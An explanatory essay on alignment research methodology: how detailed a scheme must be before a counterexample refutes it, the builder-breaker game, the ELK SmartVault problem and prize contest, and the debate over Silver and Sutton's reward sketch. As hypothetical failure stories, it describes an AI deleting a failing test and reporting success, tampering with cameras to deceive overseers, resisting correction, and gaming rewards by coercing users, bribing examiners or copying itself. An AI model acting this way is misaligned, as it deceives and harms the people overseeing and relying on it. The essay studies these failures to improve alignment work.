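# How precisely an alignment scheme must be specified before it can be broken

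## What is in dispute when one version of an alignment scheme is broken?

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what their developers intend, and an alignment scheme is a proposed way of building or training an AI to do so. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a research plan from Google DeepMind, defines misalignment as an AI system knowingly causing harm against the intent of its developer. One of its examples is a system that confidently gives answers it knows are wrong but which stand up to human checking.

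The most familiar scheme, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has people rate an AI's outputs with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, then trains the AI to produce more of the kind they approve. The 2023 essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* notes that this worked well for the models of its day, including ChatGPT, but predicts that it will fail for systems far more capable than their raters, because the raters will not be able to judge the systems' work reliably. Researchers have proposed successors known as scalable oversight, which are methods that help people judge work they could not judge unaided. In one of these, debate, two AI systems argue over the answer to a question, a human judge picks the winner, and training rewards the winning system.

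Most of these successors are sketches that engineers could build in many ways. A critic fills in the missing details and shows that the resulting version fails. The proposer answers that this version was never proposed. Both can be right, because they are often arguing about different claims.

### Why schemes appear as sketches

The simplest reason is that some parts do not exist yet. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a company might argue that an AI research assistant trained by debate will not sabotage its work. (A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a given setting.) The argument needs an "exploration guarantee", which is evidence that the debaters are not avoiding some winning moves during training to keep those moves from being reinforced. The researchers say that nobody knows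 how to get a robust exploration guarantee, and they list six ideas that might lead to one. They call the details of the sketch hypothetical. The debate protocol they had in mind was still unpublished, though they expected the argument to carry over to other protocols.

Shah and colleagues call their approach exploratory because the field is moving fast, and they expect it to change with new evidence. Carlsmith's *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025) presents a four-step scheme as a sketch of his "high-level best-guess".

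Sometimes specifying a scheme in more detail would be wasted effort. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) leave out details that they think would not affect whether a scheme fails. They compare this to a mathematician who writes an informal proof, expecting that it could be made formal if needed.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects that the safety case "sketches" and "templates" produced by alignment researchers depart from practice in safety-critical industries, where a safety case is used to manage hazards throughout a system's life. A sketch of a scheme that nobody has built cannot yet be used this way.

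### A sketch, an attack and a reply

Suppose a researcher proposes to "train the AI on human approval". People rate what the AI does, and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely. The proposal leaves at least three design choices open:

- What does the rater see: only the AI's report on its work, the report plus a full record of the work, or the report plus a second AI's criticism?
- When does the rater judge: at once, or a month later?
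- Does training stop when the company releases the AI, or continue?

Each of these choices is a free variable. A version of the scheme is one concrete way of settling all three. The first choice has three options and the others have two each, so the loose description allows a family of twelve versions.

Real families of schemes are larger and less clearly bounded. Paul Christiano (2021), in *My research methodology*, discusses imitative generalization, a scheme that searches for a model of the world that people can understand and that predicts the data well. He calls it vague enough to count as "a whole family of algorithms". The details it leaves open include how to represent the understandable models, how to search through them, and which to treat as more probable before seeing any data.

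Suppose a critic considers the version of the approval scheme in which the rater sees only the report and judges it at once, and training stops at release. The critic describes a company that asks the AI to repair a billing program that fails one of its tests. The AI deletes the test and reports that every remaining test passes. The rater approves, so training strengthens the habit of deleting tests. This is a counterexample, meaning a described situation in which a scheme, or one version of it, gives a clearly bad result. The situation need not have happened or even be likely. Christiano and colleagues require the situation to be logically consistent and physically possible, and the outcome to be unambiguously bad.

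The proposer replies, "That is not the version I meant. The rater was always going to see criticism from a second AI, which would have pointed out the missing test."

The critic has broken two of the twelve versions. The counterexample relies on two settings, the bare report and the immediate rating. If the rating came a month later, customers with wrong bills would already have complained. The counterexample works whether or not training continues after release, so it breaks both versions that have those two settings. It doesn't break the other ten, but that doesn't show that any of them works.

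### Four claims a proposer may be making

Whether those two broken versions matter depends on what the proposer was claiming in the first place:

- **(a) This written version works.** The proposer has settled the choices on paper and stands by them.
- **(b) The obvious version works.** A competent reader who built the scheme from the sketch, filling the gaps in the natural way, would get a good result.
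- **(c) Some version works.** At least one of the twelve is good, though the proposer may not know which.
- **(d) The family deserves research.** Approval training is a sensible place to spend effort.

Saying that a scheme "works" may mean that it succeeds in every plausible situation, or only that it usually does. Christiano uses the stricter sense and rules out an algorithm as soon as he can tell one plausible story of how it goes badly wrong. The case of the deleted test does not refute a proposer who claims only that approval training usually works, because describing one case does not show how often such cases arise. The verdicts that follow use the stricter sense.

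If the proposer had written down "report only, rated at once", the deleted test refutes the claim. Adding a second AI afterwards is a repair that produces a new version with a new claim, which somebody must then examine. The only way to save the original is to find a fault in the counterexample, for instance by arguing that an AI trained this way would never learn to delete tests.

A critic who attacks the obvious version of a scheme must show both that this version fails and that it is the natural reading of the sketch. The first point is about how AI systems behave. The second is about what the proposer wrote and what a competent engineer would build from it, so technical work on the counterexample can't settle it. For example, the deleted test refutes the claim if the natural reading of "human approval" is a quick rating of a finished report, but not if any sensible engineer would have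 shown the rater more.

Christiano concludes only that his counterexample to imitative generalization breaks "the most obvious implementations", and he leaves open whether a refined version could cope. In the counterexample, an AI predicts everything by simulating the world at the level of atoms, so the search for an accurate model gives people no reason to include the facts they care about. He then notices that this story is inconsistent, because a computer cannot run a detailed simulation of a world that includes that same computer. A more complicated story without the inconsistency brought the difficulty back. Counterexamples therefore have versions too, and finding a flaw in one version does not rescue the scheme.

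The claim that **some version** works is far harder to refute, because refuting it requires showing that every version in the family fails. A counterexample to one version shows only that this version fails, so another may still work. Even breaking eleven versions out of twelve would not refute the claim.

To refute it, a critic needs a family-wide objection, an argument that every version fails because of something all versions share. A good way to look for one is to check which settings a counterexample depends on. The deleted test depends on two and breaks two versions. A harm that customers would never notice would depend only on the bare report, whatever the timing, and would break four. A counterexample that depends on no setting breaks all twelve. Suppose the AI can produce a harmful result that no rater will recognise as harmful, whatever the rater sees and however long the rater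 waits. Every version trains on a person's judgement, so every version rewards that result. Changing a setting would not help the proposer, who would have to dispute the supposition, perhaps by arguing that a second AI would always make the harm visible.

Christiano tells a story of this kind against schemes in which AI assistants help people evaluate plans, including debate. An AI learns a model of the world through a search too large for anyone to divide into pieces that assistants could redo. The model covers events outside any camera's view, such as what code a distant computer is running. If people refuse to use the model, they lose out to competitors who use it. If they use it, the AI may find a plan in which unseen computers tamper with the cameras and produce a convincing fiction, and the assistants have no way to tell the human judge. The story doesn't depend on how the assistants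 divide their work or take turns. Christiano and colleagues go further and argue that a serious problem remains even if such assistants work as well as anyone could hope. Assuming the best option for every unspecified detail is a strong way to argue against a family of schemes, because it leaves the proposer no better version to offer.

A critic has to check case by case how many versions of a scheme a counterexample breaks. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* sorted proposals for training a "reporter", a component that answers questions about what an AI has worked out, including things people cannot see. The center received 197 proposals and grouped about 90% of them into main families, according to the counterexample that breaks each family. One family rewarded reporters whose answers vary with the AI's internal state. A single counterexample broke the whole family,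 because a reporter can use that state as a source of random numbers and give any answer that fits the video people see. Another family rewarded reporters for being useful to a second AI. In the first counterexample to this family, the reporter hides a secret code in the phrasing of its answers, but some proposals had already blocked this, for example by stripping out the phrasing. To break those, the center had to find a harder counterexample that relied on an additional pessimistic assumption about the world.

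The claim that some version of a scheme works is hard to refute partly because it can be so weak. "Approval by a rater who is never wrong" is also a version of training on human approval, and it works by definition. A proposer can always defend the claim by counting more schemes as versions, and there is no agreed rule against this. In the comments under his essay, Christiano remarks that "there aren't clean lines" between a big change to an algorithm and a new algorithm. So the claim is worth arguing over only once the proposer has said which versions count and how much they may require. Christiano and colleagues, for example, count a solution only if it needs little more computation than training the AI without it.

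A critic may also grant the claim and remain pessimistic. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of alignment proposals, argues in *AGI ruin* (2022) that people are not on course to solve the difficulties he lists in time and on the first attempt that matters, though he does not claim that any of them is impossible to solve in principle. The existence of a working version would therefore not answer his argument unless someone found it in time.

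**The case for research.** A broken version is only evidence here, and its weight depends on which version broke. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that the family contains a working version. If it contains none, any version the critic examines will break. If it does contain one, a crude first attempt would still probably break, say 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule, seeing that attempt break should lower the observer's estimate from 30% to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.70), or about 28%. Now suppose the critic instead breaks the proposer's best candidate, which had only a 40% chance of breaking if the family contains a working version. The estimate should then fall to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.70), or about 15%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why breaking the strongest version is better evidence than breaking the handiest one.

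The decision also depends on the alternatives. In Yudkowsky's *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), Christiano replies that the difficulties raised against his scheme are legitimate, but that rival approaches face them too. If he is right, the objections lower confidence in alignment generally but give no reason to switch to another approach. Buhl and colleagues make only the research claim when they write that their sketch cannot yet support a strong argument for safety, but that better techniques could make it much stronger. The Alignment Research Center even paid for broken schemes, giving 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 to proposals that overcame all the counterexamples it had already listed. It published new counterexamples to the winning ideas in the same announcement.

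### How the claims get mixed up

In ordinary speech, "debate" can mean a particular training procedure, the procedure most people would try first, everything that resembles it, or a line of research. "Debate works" and "debate fails" can therefore each mean at least four things, which makes it easy to shift from one claim to another.

A proposer slides between claims by presenting a sketch as confidently as if its obvious version worked, retreating to "some version works" under attack, and returning to the original confidence once the critic has left. After the deleted test, the approval proposer can fairly say that ten versions remain, but that is no reason to train a real system on any of them. The critic slides in the other direction by breaking two versions and then announcing that training on human approval is hopeless, which would require an objection to the whole family, or that nobody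 should study it, which would require both that objection and a comparison with the alternatives.

People also attribute claims to each other that they have not made. In the comments under *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment plans*, a dialogue from late 2021, Rohin Shah, later the first author of the Google DeepMind plan, described a future in which developers use debate with no additions and humanity survives. A reader began asking how the plan would limit what the AI could consider. Shah answered that he had no plan to save the world. He was describing a case in which people take a huge risk without good reason to expect success, and happen to get away with it. That is a weaker claim than saying the obvious version works. To refute it, a critic would have to show that the lucky outcome is close to impossible, which a plausible failure story does not do.

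Another commenter in the same thread separated three questions. He argued that the most straightforward debate setup would probably produce an AI with destructive aims. He said it was a different issue whether "probably" meant 80% or 99.9%, and "yet another question" whether additions to the setup could push the figure towards zero. His argument about the straightforward setup did not answer that last question.

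## How much detail does the builder-breaker method ask of each side?

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center wanted a way to argue about sketches of alignment schemes without first settling every unspecified detail. They treat the argument as a game between a builder, who proposes a scheme, and a breaker, who describes how it might fail. Either side may leave details vague, provided it could fill them in on request. One person can play both roles, and in *My research methodology*, Christiano describes his work as alternating between thinking of an alignment algorithm and a story about how it fails.

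### One round on the SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues introduce the game with an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond from thieves. Its sensors and actuators are too complicated for people to operate, so an AI operates them. The core of the AI is a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the video the camera would record next. People judge which predicted videos look good, a second model learns to predict those judgements, and the AI searches for actions that lead to a good-looking video.

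Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a convincing fake or put a screen in front of the camera. The video would look fine, so people would approve. But to predict that video correctly, the predictor must have represented the tampering somewhere in its calculations. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI to disclose such facts. The researchers look for a way to train a reporter, an extra output attached to the predictor that uses its calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

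A round has five steps:

1. The builder proposes a scheme. The baseline scheme trains the reporter only on scenarios simple enough for people to be sure of the right answer, for instance because a weak AI is choosing the actions. The hope is that the reporter will go on answering honestly in scenarios that people cannot judge.
2. The breaker proposes a test case, meaning a hypothetical world in which the scheme might fail. In this one, the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets, but with different ones.
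3. The builder describes the reporter that training should produce in that world. Here it is a "direct translator", which converts the predictor's conclusions into terms that people use.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead. Here it is a "human simulator", which works out what a person would believe after watching the video.
5. The builder can argue that the breaker's scenario is implausible. One way is to keep asking for details until an inconsistency turns up. Another is to show that training would produce the good reporter after all.

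If the builder's argument succeeds, the breaker needs a new counterexample. If it fails, the builder needs a new scheme.

A Bayes net is a diagram whose arrows show which variables depend on which others, and by how much. Anyone who knows the values of some variables can use it to calculate the probabilities of the others' values. The predictor's net might have a variable for every point in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point. A person's net might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack". The direct translator would find the diamond among the points and set the person's variable to match. The human simulator would ignore the points and calculate what the person would conclude from the video and the actions alone.

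In the training scenarios people always judge correctly, so the two reporters give identical answers and get identical scores. Their answers differ when a stronger AI finds a way to tamper that no person could detect. The translator then answers that the diamond is gone, and the simulator answers that it is still there. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which of the two training would produce. Since they want a scheme that works in the worst case, the breaker wins by showing that a failure is possible, unless the builder can give a reason why it won't happen.

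### What the round left open

The baseline scheme is far less detailed than a program. It doesn't specify how the AI searches for actions, whether the AI commits to a whole plan at once or adjusts as it goes, or how the predictor learns about plans more sophisticated than any it has seen. The researchers mention each of these gaps in a footnote but don't fill them, because the counterexample doesn't depend on them. Every label in the training data records a person's judgement of a video and some actions, so a reporter that imitates such judgements will fit the data perfectly, even with a better search procedure.

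The breaker leaves even more unspecified. No one can describe an entire hypothetical world, and the researchers point out that most facts about it, such as who is president in 2024, have no bearing on the scheme. Their test case specifies only how the predictor works and how the people who label the data reach their answers.

Both settings are unrealistic, since a real neural network would not reason with a single, neat Bayes net. Christiano and colleagues reply that a predictor *could* work this way, and that a worst-case scheme must work even if it does. They also think it would be strange for a scheme to fail on a simple predictor but succeed on a more complicated one. This second reply is weaker because it rests on intuition, though they report similar counterexamples in several other simple test cases.

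"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also assumes, in the builder's favour, that the people labelling the data never make mistakes. If they did, the simulator would copy their mistakes and score better than the translator.

One open detail did matter, which was regularization, meaning any way of making training favour some models over others that fit the data equally well, such as penalising complexity. The baseline scheme needs some form of it if the reporter is to generalise at all. The breaker can't dismiss it, because it could affect whether training produces the translator or the simulator. The researchers postponed the question but restricted the breaker in the meantime. For example, the breaker could not propose a reporter that answers correctly unless the year is 2022 and then says "banana", because the researchers expected any realistic regularization to prevent that. When a detail hasn't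 been settled, it seems fair to rule out failures that any sensible choice would remove.

### When the builder has to add detail

Research at the center usually starts from an idea that could become many different schemes, such as "only label the cases we're confident about". The breaker first looks for a counterexample to the whole family. The builder fills in more details only if that proves difficult, to make the breaker's job easier. Christiano gives the same order in *My research methodology* and adds that failure stories become easier to tell as an algorithm becomes more concrete.

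This is the reverse of the dispute over the deleted test, where the proposer added a detail (a second AI that criticises the work) to escape an attack. A builder who adds details during the game has fewer ways to answer later attacks. It is easy to ask this of someone who plays both roles or shares an office with the breaker, but a proposer with a reputation to defend has less reason to do it.

Either side can be vague, but it must be able to give more detail. Christiano and colleagues write that if a vague counterexample turned out to have no precise form, they would take it as a sign that they had trusted their intuitions too far. The builder may also demand particular details. For instance, the researchers model human learning as a change to a Bayes net, and they say that a builder could object that the model omits some important property of real learning. The breaker would then have to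 provide a test case that includes that property.

The later rounds show that a breaker needs little detail to defeat a proposal. The builder next proposes that a trusted person operate the SmartVault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the result truthfully. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits flaw 9, while an observer checks flaws 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates the observer gets the answer wrong and loses points. The breaker responds with a reporter that checks for all hundred flaws. It matches the operator's labels perfectly but still misses an attack that relies on physics no human understands.

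So the builder proposes using AI assistants to teach people the missing physics. There are many ways to train such assistants, and the researchers leave "a huge number of details" open because they believe their counterexample covers them all. They even assume the assistants are honest. The breaker replies that assistants able to explain everything the predictor has learned might take far more computation to train than the predictor itself, and the researchers accept only schemes that add a little.

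This reply is hard to challenge because the breaker can keep saying no each time the builder asks whether people could learn some fact by a particular method. Christiano and colleagues say they don't see how the builder would catch such a breaker in a contradiction. The builder would need a general argument that groups of people doing science can learn anything a neural network can. Without one, the breaker wins the round despite having specified very little.

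The builder then tries regularization, looking for a term that would penalise the human simulator more than the direct translator. An appendix gives pseudocode (program steps written for human readers) for these penalties.

| What training penalises | Why this should hurt the simulator | The breaker's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | It must contain a whole model of human reasoning | If the predictor is large enough, the translator is more complex still |
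| Computing time | It must redo a person's reasoning for every question | That reasoning may be cheap for the questions that come up in training |
| Reliance on late stages of the predictor's calculation | It needs the finished video | What people will believe may become clear before the truth does, as when a robber rigs the camera first and steals later |
| Working with many different predictors | It needs only the video, whatever else the predictor contains | A bad reporter can check for the expected predictor and give nonsense answers with any other |
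| Inconsistency across different inputs | It treats each input separately | A bad reporter can learn to look consistent |

The researchers gradually become less sure of the breaker's case. They think the same counterexample defeats essentially every penalty on complexity, so they don't specify a particular penalty. They can't rule out that a clever choice of training questions would save a scheme that penalizes computing time. They describe their argument against consistency checks as very far from watertight. By then the builder had proposed specific algorithms, and the breaker had to assume more about the world to break them. Both sides can be vague while the breaker is winning easily and need to be precise only when the result is close.

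In the comments under Christiano's essay, Yudkowsky instead asked for schemes concrete enough that an ordinary machine-learning engineer could write a skeleton of the code.

### What the prize contest asked of outsiders

A builder and breaker who work together can ask each other what they meant, but a breaker can't as easily question strangers who send in a proposal. The Alignment Research Center dealt with this early in the ELK work by restating several outsiders' ideas in its own words and giving one or two counterexamples to each, which left the breaker to decide what each proposal was.

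The contest it ran in early 2022 put the choice back in the entrants' hands. The rules, in the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, describe a trade-off between precision and self-criticism, and allow three kinds of entry:

- a broad idea, together with the entrant's own new counterexample showing why that whole category fails;
- a proposal clear enough that the judges could see how to implement it "without wondering if that's really what you meant";
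- a broad or informal idea, together with one very specific instance of it.

An entrant could therefore be as vague as they liked, so long as they either broke the idea themselves or named a version for the judges to attack. Naming a version is especially useful because it settles in advance what the breaker should examine. The rules don't cover what happens to the broad idea if that version breaks. By the reasoning about families, the idea would survive unless the counterexample depended only on features that every version shares.

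Anyone proposing a new form of regularization also had to have in mind at least one concrete case with all the features that made the center's test cases hard, and to confirm that their penalty favoured the direct translator in that case. The center had published a list of these features, one of which was that the predictor's net can be arbitrarily larger than the person's. Entrants could also argue that some of the features were impossible or contradicted each other, which is the builder's fifth step applied to the center's own test cases.

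A proposal could win a prize without solving ELK. For $5,000, it had to survive every counterexample already on the list, so that the breaker would "need to specify something new about the test case". The top prize of $50,000 was for a proposal the center had not considered that either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break. If several people sent in similar ideas, the center could post a counterexample in the comments, and later entries had to deal with that one too.

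The Alignment Research Center counted 30 distinct proposals from 25 people in an interim announcement, *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, and awarded $70,000 to eight of them. In the final results, it gave 32 prizes and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000 each, together worth $274,000, but nobody won the top prize. The center wrote that most submissions explored approaches it had already considered, and that it had underestimated how much the proposals would converge. If outsiders working from a short brief mostly arrive at the same few families of proposals, a breaker who attacks whole families wastes little effort on ideas that nobody holds.

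The contest rules did not settle when two counterexamples count as the same one. Several people proposed penalising a reporter for reading too many parts of the predictor, while letting it choose which parts to read. The center's counterexample had the same structure as one already on its list, but was not technically identical. The center called the case for a prize "a little bit ambiguous", and was glad that most of these proposals had other ingredients that took a more complex counterexample to break. The judges also admitted that they made many fuzzy decisions and applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest.

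Another entry shows what happens when a scheme depends on a word that nobody can define. Sam Marks proposed requiring the reporter to be continuous. A robber might put a screen in front of the camera while stealing the diamond, and get faster with each attempt. On the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames of the video, so a viewer can no longer notice it. The ninth and tenth attempts are almost the same event, so the direct translator gives almost the same answers about both, but the human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". Training could therefore penalise a reporter whose answers change a lot when the world changes only a little.

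The proposal needs a definition of "a little". The simplest reading is that the predictor's internal state has barely changed. But if the predictor stores its conclusions as sentences, inserting the word "not" changes its state only slightly while greatly changing what the state represents. The center considered other readings, which also failed, and wrote that it had not seen or found a definition that worked. This doesn't show that no definition could work, so some version of the proposal might succeed, but nobody can build it until someone supplies the definition.

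### How precise a failure story must be

To break an ELK scheme, Christiano and colleagues require the breaker to describe a case where the AI gives a clearly wrong answer to a question it understands, despite having the information to answer correctly. A thief swapping the diamond for a fake and running away provides such a case. If the thief instead replaced the diamond's atoms one by one over many years, the case would not count, because people could reasonably disagree about whether the original diamond was still there. The researchers have no formal definition of what an AI knows and rely on human judgement instead. They argue that this does little harm as long as the known schemes fail in indisputable cases.

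The rest of a failure story can begin as an outline. In *My research methodology*, Christiano takes the story of an AI that fools people through hacked cameras and lists details the breaker could add, each of which is a chance to notice that the story makes no sense. The breaker could say how the AI deceives people, perhaps by changing configuration files to open a security hole and then sending an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker. The breaker could also say what the attacker corrupts, such as the benchmarks people use to evaluate a new computing cluster, and specify the AI's planning procedure, down to the share of the budget that goes to human evaluations.

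In Christiano's story against imitative generalization, the AI simulates the world atom by atom. The scheme searches for a model based on how probable it seems to people beforehand and how well they can predict with it. A model that describes only atoms already predicts the camera's data as well as any model could. Adding a statement of which atoms make up a person or a diamond would not improve the predictions, and it would make the model less probable because the statement might be false. So the search leaves it out, and people can't use the resulting model to learn what they want to know.

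That version failed because the simulation would have had to include the computer running it. In the rebuilt story, the AI has to reason about some parts of the world in a rough, high-level way, but its concepts are still lower-level than human ones, or alien to us. The difficulty returns because it never depended on a complete simulation, only on a model that predicts well without using the concepts people care about. In the SmartVault version, the best net might have no variable for "diamond" or "robber", or might keep the variables and change what they mean.

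A commenter still objected that people would notice the model told them nothing about the things they cared about, and would send the AI back to find another. Christiano's general rule suggests an answer, since he rejects a scheme if it leads to misalignment *or* if it can't compete with unaligned AI. People could refuse the alien model, but they would then need another that predicts about as well, and under the story's assumptions the search can't find one. The builder can fairly question whether that is plausible.

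Christiano also lets the builder rule out stories by assumption. He states something he is willing to take for granted about the world and discards every story that conflicts with it. This narrows the range of cases the scheme is claimed to handle, but the restriction is explicit.

A failure story can also be too general to use. Rohin Shah, summarising the essay for his *Alignment Newsletter*, wrote that his one core worry was that nobody can fully control what patterns of thought an algorithm will learn, or how they will behave in new circumstances. He thought he could raise this against any scheme. Christiano replied that the worry didn't have "quite the type signature I'm looking for". In programming, a type signature specifies the kinds of input a function takes and the kind of output it returns. Christiano meant that a failure story has to be a series of events that ends badly, and a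 worry is not one. To turn it into one, he would ask how the AI is thinking and why that leads it to kill someone.

Shah then offered a template in which training gives the AI a rule of thumb that works in every circumstance the designers considered, but one they overlooked arises and the rule fails. Christiano said he basically starts there, but would want to know what about the particular rule and circumstance makes the result deadly. That detail matters in practice because the template fits every scheme equally well, so it can't show that one scheme is worse than another, and it gives the builder nothing to repair.

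Christiano says he can ask for more detail about any part of the breaker's story, but only a limited number of times before he has to admit that it seems plausible enough, since nobody could write out a billion parameters of an imaginary AI. He conceded that deciding when to stop takes discretion. Shah thought well of the method but said he couldn't apply it himself because he couldn't yet reproduce Christiano's intuitions about when to stop. This is a serious limitation, because two careful people can follow the same steps and disagree about whether the breaker has won, with no way to settle it within the method except to ask for more detail.

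A builder who keeps adding detail eventually has a program, which Christiano would then run and test. A breaker can never describe a failure completely, because a story about the world always leaves something out. In contrast, theorists who study ordinary algorithms can write down every point and connection of a network on which an algorithm runs slowly. Christiano thinks this difference between breakers and theorists is usually one of degree, since theorists rarely need to write out the whole network either. He notes that cryptography also began with informal stories about attacks.

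### Opponents or colleagues

Everything so far assumes that the breaker wants the most useful counterexample, not just the easiest one. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (Demski, 2022) makes this explicit by treating the game as cooperative. Both players are mapping the space of proposals, and each tries to prevent a different error, either accepting a bad plan or rejecting a good one. A helpful breaker therefore looks for counterexamples that rule out as many similar proposals as possible.

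Demski gives the breaker two jobs. The first is to show that an assumption is implausible by describing a plausible case in which it is false. The second is to find a gap in the argument by describing a case that fits all of the assumptions and still ends badly. The builder can fill the gap with a more detailed argument or another assumption, though each added assumption is another way for the plan to fail.

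On this account, the level of detail in an objection is informative. If the builder offers an informal sketch and the breaker responds with a fiddly technical point, that is a good sign for the sketch, because a breaker who could have broken the whole idea should have done so. This inference holds only if the breaker is trying to help. Demski adds that a breaker may sense that a plan is doomed but find only technical faults. The breaker then has to rule out one version after another, which is slow, but he counts it as progress.

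Demski also relaxes the worst-case rule, so builders need not claim that a scheme will work in every plausible situation. A builder who claims only that it will *probably* work can answer an unlikely counterexample by stating an assumption about how unlikely it is, but must be able to defend that assumption. The breaker must then ask whether many similar counterexamples, each improbable, add up to too much risk.

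Demski also warns against mistaking the breaker's statements for forecasts. For example, the breaker claims that rewards alone can't rule out wireheading, in which an AI trained by reward seizes control of the reward signal. Someone who reads the alignment literature might conclude that researchers confidently expect this to happen. Demski thinks a plan that relied on wireheading would be about as hopeless as one that relied on its absence.

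One commenter objected that the game pushes researchers to treat each speculative danger as real and design around it, until they are exploring "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space". He gave the example of rewarding an AI for approaching a diamond. The breaker says the AI might learn to care about the reward process instead, so the builder abandons simple reward training for something elaborate. The commenter would rather find out which training conditions produce which result. Demski answered that the builder is free to make that argument, and wondered whether the problem was how he applied the method. Demski is right about the rules, but the worst-case version of the game does encourage what the commenter feared, because the builder has to start over whenever a failure is merely possible.

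In December 2021 Christiano and colleagues hoped that by the end of 2022 they would be much closer to solving ELK, or at least to understanding what makes it difficult. Christiano put the chance that ELK is solvable in the worst case at perhaps 50%. The Alignment Research Center broke every scheme the contest produced. It then published a paper on formalizing the presumption of independence, which means treating quantities as unrelated until someone finds a connection, and described this open problem as central to its approach to ELK. Since 2025 it has pursued the more measurable goal of estimating properties of a neural network's outputs more efficiently than random sampling can.

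This looks like the path Demski describes from an "early game" of informal plans and objections to a "late game" in which both are formal. The informal version remained a way to train researchers after the contest ended. A November 2025 post of advice for people working on the core problems of alignment still links to *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*.

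## Why do critics ask for pseudocode?

The builder-breaker game lets a proposer start with a loose idea and add detail when the breaker needs it. Some critics ask for the detail first, as pseudocode that a programmer could implement.

Yudkowsky asked for a skeleton of the code in 2021, in reply to a remark in *My research methodology*. Christiano had described an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction as "an extreme and somewhat strange failure mode", and thought people should be able to avoid it whatever the facts about AI turn out to be. Yudkowsky answered that any simple scheme people could write down at the time would produce this behaviour by default. He suspected Christiano of tacitly assuming technology nobody had invented. Christiano could have answered him with a scheme that an engineer could start coding, but not by saying that he expected to sketch a research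 approach later.

Another commenter objected that most possible bridges would fall down, yet anyone who bets on real bridges staying up will reliably win money. The reply was that this only works if someone can sketch a bridge that stands. Christiano preferred a comparison with software. Insecure software is also the default in some sense, but he sees the insecurity as a mistake the designer could have avoided.

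Christiano and the critics were partly arguing about different claims. Christiano's essay gives a 25–50% chance of finding a scheme for which nobody can tell a plausible failure story. The lack of code today counts against someone who claims to have a solution already, but it doesn't refute his estimate.

### Silver and Sutton's sketch

The same demand is central to a dispute about reinforcement learning that began in April 2025. In reinforcement learning, an AI agent tries things out, a piece of code called the reward function scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025), two pioneers of the field, predict that agents trained mainly this way will go far beyond systems trained mainly on human data.

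Silver and Sutton object to training on human ratings because people rate an action before anyone knows whether it works. If an expert rates a health assistant's advice this way, the assistant can't learn strategies that the expert doesn't appreciate. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which come from the consequences of an action, such as a user's resting heart rate, an exam result or a carbon dioxide measurement. People can supply grounded rewards too, for example by reporting whether a cake tasted good.

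An agent that maximises a single signal of this kind would not be a general assistant that users can steer. Silver and Sutton sketch a way round this in a few paragraphs. A neural network takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, and outputs the reward as a single number. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken, and if they ask to learn Spanish, it might return exam results. The system has two levels. The agent pursues these grounded signals, and the user's feedback on how satisfied they are adjusts the network, changing which signals count.

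They claim only that grounded rewards are not necessarily at odds with steerable AI, that the sketched approach may work, and that other approaches may also be possible. This is close to the weak claim that some version works. In a later passage on safety, they go further and argue that people can often correct a misaligned reward function by trial and error. For example, if an agent that makes paperclips starts to alarm people, its reward function could change before the paperclips use up the Earth's resources. They add that this does not guarantee perfect alignment and that safety needs more research.

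Steven Byrnes, who works full-time on aligning reinforcement-learning agents, published a reply within weeks, *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He presents Silver and Sutton as believing that the problem is straightforward and that they already know the broad outline of a solution, which is a stronger claim than they made. His main objection would still matter if they claimed less, because he argues that no version of their sketch works. He says that nobody, himself included, has a good plan.

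Byrnes had made the same complaint in 2023 about *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a 2022 paper by Yann LeCun, another well-known AI researcher. The paper describes an agent with "intrinsic cost modules", which play a similar role to a reward function, except that the agent tries to keep a cost low. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, from December 2025, Byrnes calls both proposals cursory and flawed, but gives the researchers credit for having a proposal at all, since most in the area don't get that far. This points to a drawback of demanding code, since researchers who publish a sketch get criticized and those who ignore the problem don't.

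### How an AI could game the simple versions

Byrnes starts with reward functions simpler than the one Silver and Sutton propose and looks for specification gaming, in which an agent scores well on the written objective in a way its designer did not want. In the standard example, an agent in a boat-racing game collected points by spinning in circles instead of finishing the course. Byrnes's own examples assume a far more capable agent.

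| Goal in words | What the reward function measures | How a capable AI could score well |
|---|---|---|
| Improve the user's fitness | Heart rate, sleep, steps on a wearable tracker | Force the user to exercise on pain of death, drug them to sleep, or attach the tracker to a paint shaker |
| Teach the user Spanish over five years | Exam results | Bribe or threaten the examiner, or make copies of itself that gather money in case it helps |
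| Satisfy the user | The feedback the user gives | Force the user to give good feedback |
| Support human well-being | Signals of happiness and distress | Alter people so that they give off the right signals |

The last two rows are responses to Silver, who had said in a podcast that as soon as an agent made too many paperclips, it could pick up on people's distress and change course. He also said he didn't claim to have the answers and that the problem needs an enormous amount of research. Byrnes asked what source code would give an AI the overall goal of supporting human well-being. "Please, write something down," he wrote, and promised to explain how an AI could game whatever was written.

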